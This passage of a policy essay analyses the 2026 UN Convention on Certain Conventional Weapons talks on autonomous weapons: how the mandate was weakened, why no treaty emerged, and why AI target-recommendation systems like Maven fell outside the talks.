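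The group reached consensus partly by leaving things out of its final report. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, records delegates listing the omissions at a preparatory meeting a week later. According to Brazil, every earlier draft had referred to the need for weapons to be reliable and predictable and for their use to be traceable, but the final report did not. Brazil also regretted the loss of a statement that existing law prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Cuba said explainability and ethical considerations were missing too, Mexico wanted firmer provisions on preventing bias, and Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to exercise human judgment and control.

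Austria blamed "a few delegations" for bringing fundamental changes at the last minute. The Reuters report *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cited two diplomatic sources who said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a text that most states supported. The United States had also formally asked at least six governments for their backing. One diplomat took this as a sign that the United States wanted a consensus, and it did eventually join one.

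Delegates disagreed about how much the report had kept. France thought it still had clear prohibitions and the two-part structure that many states wanted, which would ban some weapons and regulate others. Cuba thought it had lost both. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

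Some of the gaps fit the argument that states still know too little. The United States said the group had needed more time to work out when a modified weapon requires a new legal review, which is hard to decide if software changes every week. France listed the same gap, although it was open to negotiations. But ignorance can't explain the loss of traceability, since keeping records of what a weapon did would help states learn more. The Senate committee that drafted the American defence bill was able to require such records.

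### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's parties then had to decide what to do with the report at their Seventh Review Conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November. On 22 October, a group of 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, had called for a strict negotiating mandate. They proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year's sessions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. Britain did not sign. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The news agencies reported similar figures of "some 100" and "nearly 100".

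Russia held up the opening day with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference continued informally to get around the veto. Stanciuc reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

Løvold, who works for the Lex International Fund and wants a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the following days. The successive drafts in his account show what the majority gave up and in what order.

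| When | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
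| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold writes that Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing any kind of negotiation. Independent reports support the main points. A Reuters story in The Straits Times described a Friday draft that put off binding rules and asked states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures". The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed to AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that states had settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

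The verb may be the smallest of these losses. In 2009 the General Assembly called a conference to "elaborate" a legally binding treaty on the arms trade, and states adopted it four years later. Russia itself sponsored the 2019 resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. Both mandates also named a binding result. States in Geneva dropped that commitment when they replaced "protocol" with "instrument", hours before anyone proposed "elaborate".

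Governments and campaigners described the outcome very differently. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a release in which the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate to "begin drafting an instrument" as a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered-down, and Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays the Guardian's view that the talks had collapsed. Switzerland chaired the conference, so it had a reason to be pleased, but its reading is defensible because the old mandate covered only elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. The campaigners were comparing the new mandate with what 98 states had wanted.

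A group of government experts now has two years to produce a text and must report back in 2028. Thöni expects the text to set out which weapons the law of war already forbids and which ones states should regulate. The result could be binding, optional or, as France preferred, a mixture. The CCW's parties will need another consensus to turn any of it into a protocol, so Russia or the United States could block it then without breaking any promise made in 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for binding rules, as WZDM reported. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the conference, the ICRC warned that states must act now to preserve human control.

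### The reasons the opponents gave

Russia had almost stopped arguing that regulation was premature. At the September preparatory meeting, its delegate repeated that existing law applied fully and that autonomous weapons had big advantages, and saw no convincing arguments for "preventive" restrictions. Only the word "preventive" recalled the old argument, and it fits poorly with rules on weapons that armies are already using.

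The United States still argued partly that the group "simply needs more time" on several issues. Its delegate asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups of legal and technical specialists, and said the group would also have to keep up with new technology and military practice. These requests would be sensible preparation for a treaty, but the United States wanted guidelines. According to Reuters, the United States says the law of war already provides a framework, and a senior diplomat thought the US position had hardened over the previous six months. If existing law is enough, five more years of work may clarify it but will not create a need for a new law.

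Singapore used the word "premature" in September, but with a different meaning. Its delegate said that a binding treaty would be the gold standard, but that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use the weapons stayed out. On this view, a treaty would be premature for as long as the United States and Russia refused to join, even if the technology were fully mature. This is a fair warning about what a treaty can achieve, but it is useless as a test of timing because it lets the states with the most to give up decide when the time has come.

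India, which also prefers guidelines, wanted states to avoid stigmatising new technologies and to leave legitimate research alone. Campaigners want to stigmatise at least some uses of them, so more experience with the weapons is unlikely to bring India and the campaigners together.

### What the talks produced

The talks did produce a common vocabulary. Russia and the United States had both complained in earlier years that states lacked one. In September 2026 the American delegate praised the new description as flexible and clear, and said agreement had "long eluded" states, partly because the technology was changing so fast. This is the best evidence for the sceptics in the talks' history, because states agreed only once diplomats had real weapons to consider. The agreement also removed one reason for delay, but the United States still opposed a treaty.

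The talks have also produced a draft text, weakened but usable, with sections on human control, reducing risk and accountability. If a disaster suddenly made governments want a rule, they could start from this draft.

The number of supporters grew as well. Human Rights Watch counted 14 states in favour of a ban in 2016. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the draft text, and by August 2026 over 70 had said so, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The 98 states counted in November supported a binding instrument in general. These figures measure different commitments, and the campaign did the counting, but there is little doubt that support grew. It is less clear how much the increase matters, because a state with no prospect of building such weapons gives up nothing by opposing them. France and Germany are more interesting supporters because they have large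 arms industries. By the end of the conference, France was asking for a partly binding document and Germany for an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

National policies are harder to credit to the debate. The Pentagon's directive came too soon after *Losing Humanity* to be a response to it. The talks probably had more influence on later policies. Britain, whose 2011 definition of autonomous weapons had excluded every weapon it owned, said in 2022 that it opposed weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement". In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. Neither the British position nor the declaration is binding.

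In the terms of the earlier worked example, the debate improved the rule that states could adopt late but did little to raise the chance that they would adopt it in time. This preparation takes few resources, but when the possible harm is large, raising the chance of adopting a rule in time matters more than refining the draft.

### Three explanations for the missing treaty

Starting too early probably isn't why the talks stalled. Anderson and Waxman had warned that premature negotiations would lock states into rigid positions, and on the last day in Geneva a diplomat described the positions as "very, very entrenched". But formal negotiations never began, so they can't have caused the entrenchment. If the weapons' immaturity had been the obstacle, the states that know them best should have grown more willing to negotiate as the weapons matured. Instead, the United States went from describing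 a possible route to a treaty in 2023 to asking for guidelines in 2026. There is also little reason to think starting sooner would have worked, since Russia was already opposed in 2017.

Another is the consensus rule, which plainly affected the text. If each of the CCW's 128 parties independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 28 percent. Real governments do not decide independently, and most would never block a text alone, but the calculation illustrates how demanding the rule is. The Guardian reported that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is nearly right, although its parties adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

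The veto cannot be the whole explanation, because the majority could have negotiated a treaty elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the arms trade treaty at a conference that required consensus. The treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. States that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions also negotiated outside the CCW. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have had the same option for years. Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) and Løvold now urge them to use it.

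They have stayed because the CCW includes the major military powers. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate, but in September it warned against moving the talks elsewhere. India, Japan and South Korea also wanted to keep them in the CCW. In November the states that favoured a treaty softened their demands in the final hours because, as a Brazilian diplomat told Politico, they feared leaving with nothing. That fear gave Russia much of its power, because governments that will accept almost any text to avoid failure have little to bargain with against one that doesn't mind failing.

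The third explanation, that major powers want the weapons, accounts for why anyone used the veto. The Pentagon has a new command for autonomous warfare, and Russia openly praises the weapons' advantages. Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats who spoke to Politico. This fits the earlier pattern, in which rules held when armies had another way to do the job. The fit is imperfect, because a state can want some autonomous weapons and still accept limits on others, and France and Germany were willing to discuss such limits. A treaty that exempted missile defence and banned only machines that hunt people in towns would have threatened much less of what the Pentagon is buying.

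Military demand therefore seems the main cause, and the consensus rule let a handful of states overrule the rest. An early start has the least support of the three explanations. If states take the talks out of the CCW, they can escape the veto and will probably get a treaty, perhaps quickly. But nobody can make Russia or the United States join it. If they stay out, the treaty would have to work as the landmine treaty partly has, by making the weapon harder for non-members to justify, buy and sell.

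### The danger the talks left out

Throughout these years, while the CCW's parties discussed weapons that act without a person, software that proposes targets to a person spread faster. In 2017, the year the expert group first met, the Pentagon started Project Maven to find objects in drone video. Maven later grew into a system for managing targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts checked every target independently.

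The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 took the practice much further. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, now built by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate is compatible with careful checking. If each target needed an hour of one person's attention, 125 people working eight-hour shifts could have checked 1,000 targets in that time. Air forces also struck very large numbers of targets at the start of earlier wars, from lists that staff had prepared over months. To judge the checking, outsiders would need to know how many people reviewed each target, for how long, and what they saw.

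One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said that a human makes the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

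Outdated intelligence can lead to deadly strikes even without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the United States blamed out-of-date maps. So the software may have been irrelevant in Minab, or it may have passed on an outdated record to an officer who would have questioned it with more time. The first problem calls for a better database and the second for fewer targets per officer, but nobody outside the Pentagon can tell which is needed.

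Under the description that states agreed in September, a system that waits for a person to approve each strike is not an autonomous weapon. Neither the new mandate nor most of the drafts before it would restrict Maven. If states had adopted a treaty in 2014 requiring human approval for every attack, it might have held back some drones, but an army could have complied by having an officer click "approve" a thousand times a day. This supports those who said that nobody could yet know what to regulate, since campaigners and governments had built the talks around the wrong kind of system, or at least one that arrived after systems like Maven.

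They had some reason to, since a machine deciding to kill crosses a clear moral line, whereas software that ranks targets looks like ordinary staff work. Scholars such as Crootof had described the weakness of human approval by 2015, and by 2026 Stop Killer Robots was speaking of AI "in the targeting cycle". So people had raised the problem, but the CCW's parties had no mandate to act on it.

Several of the passages missing from the September report would have suited these systems well. A duty to make each strike traceable would apply as easily to software that recommends a target as to a drone that attacks one, and it would have produced the records that could settle what happened in Minab. Predictability and freedom from bias matter at least as much when an officer has only seconds to disagree with the software's recommendation. In the two years until 2028, states could restore these duties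 to the draft and extend them to any system that picks out a target, even if a person then approves the strike.
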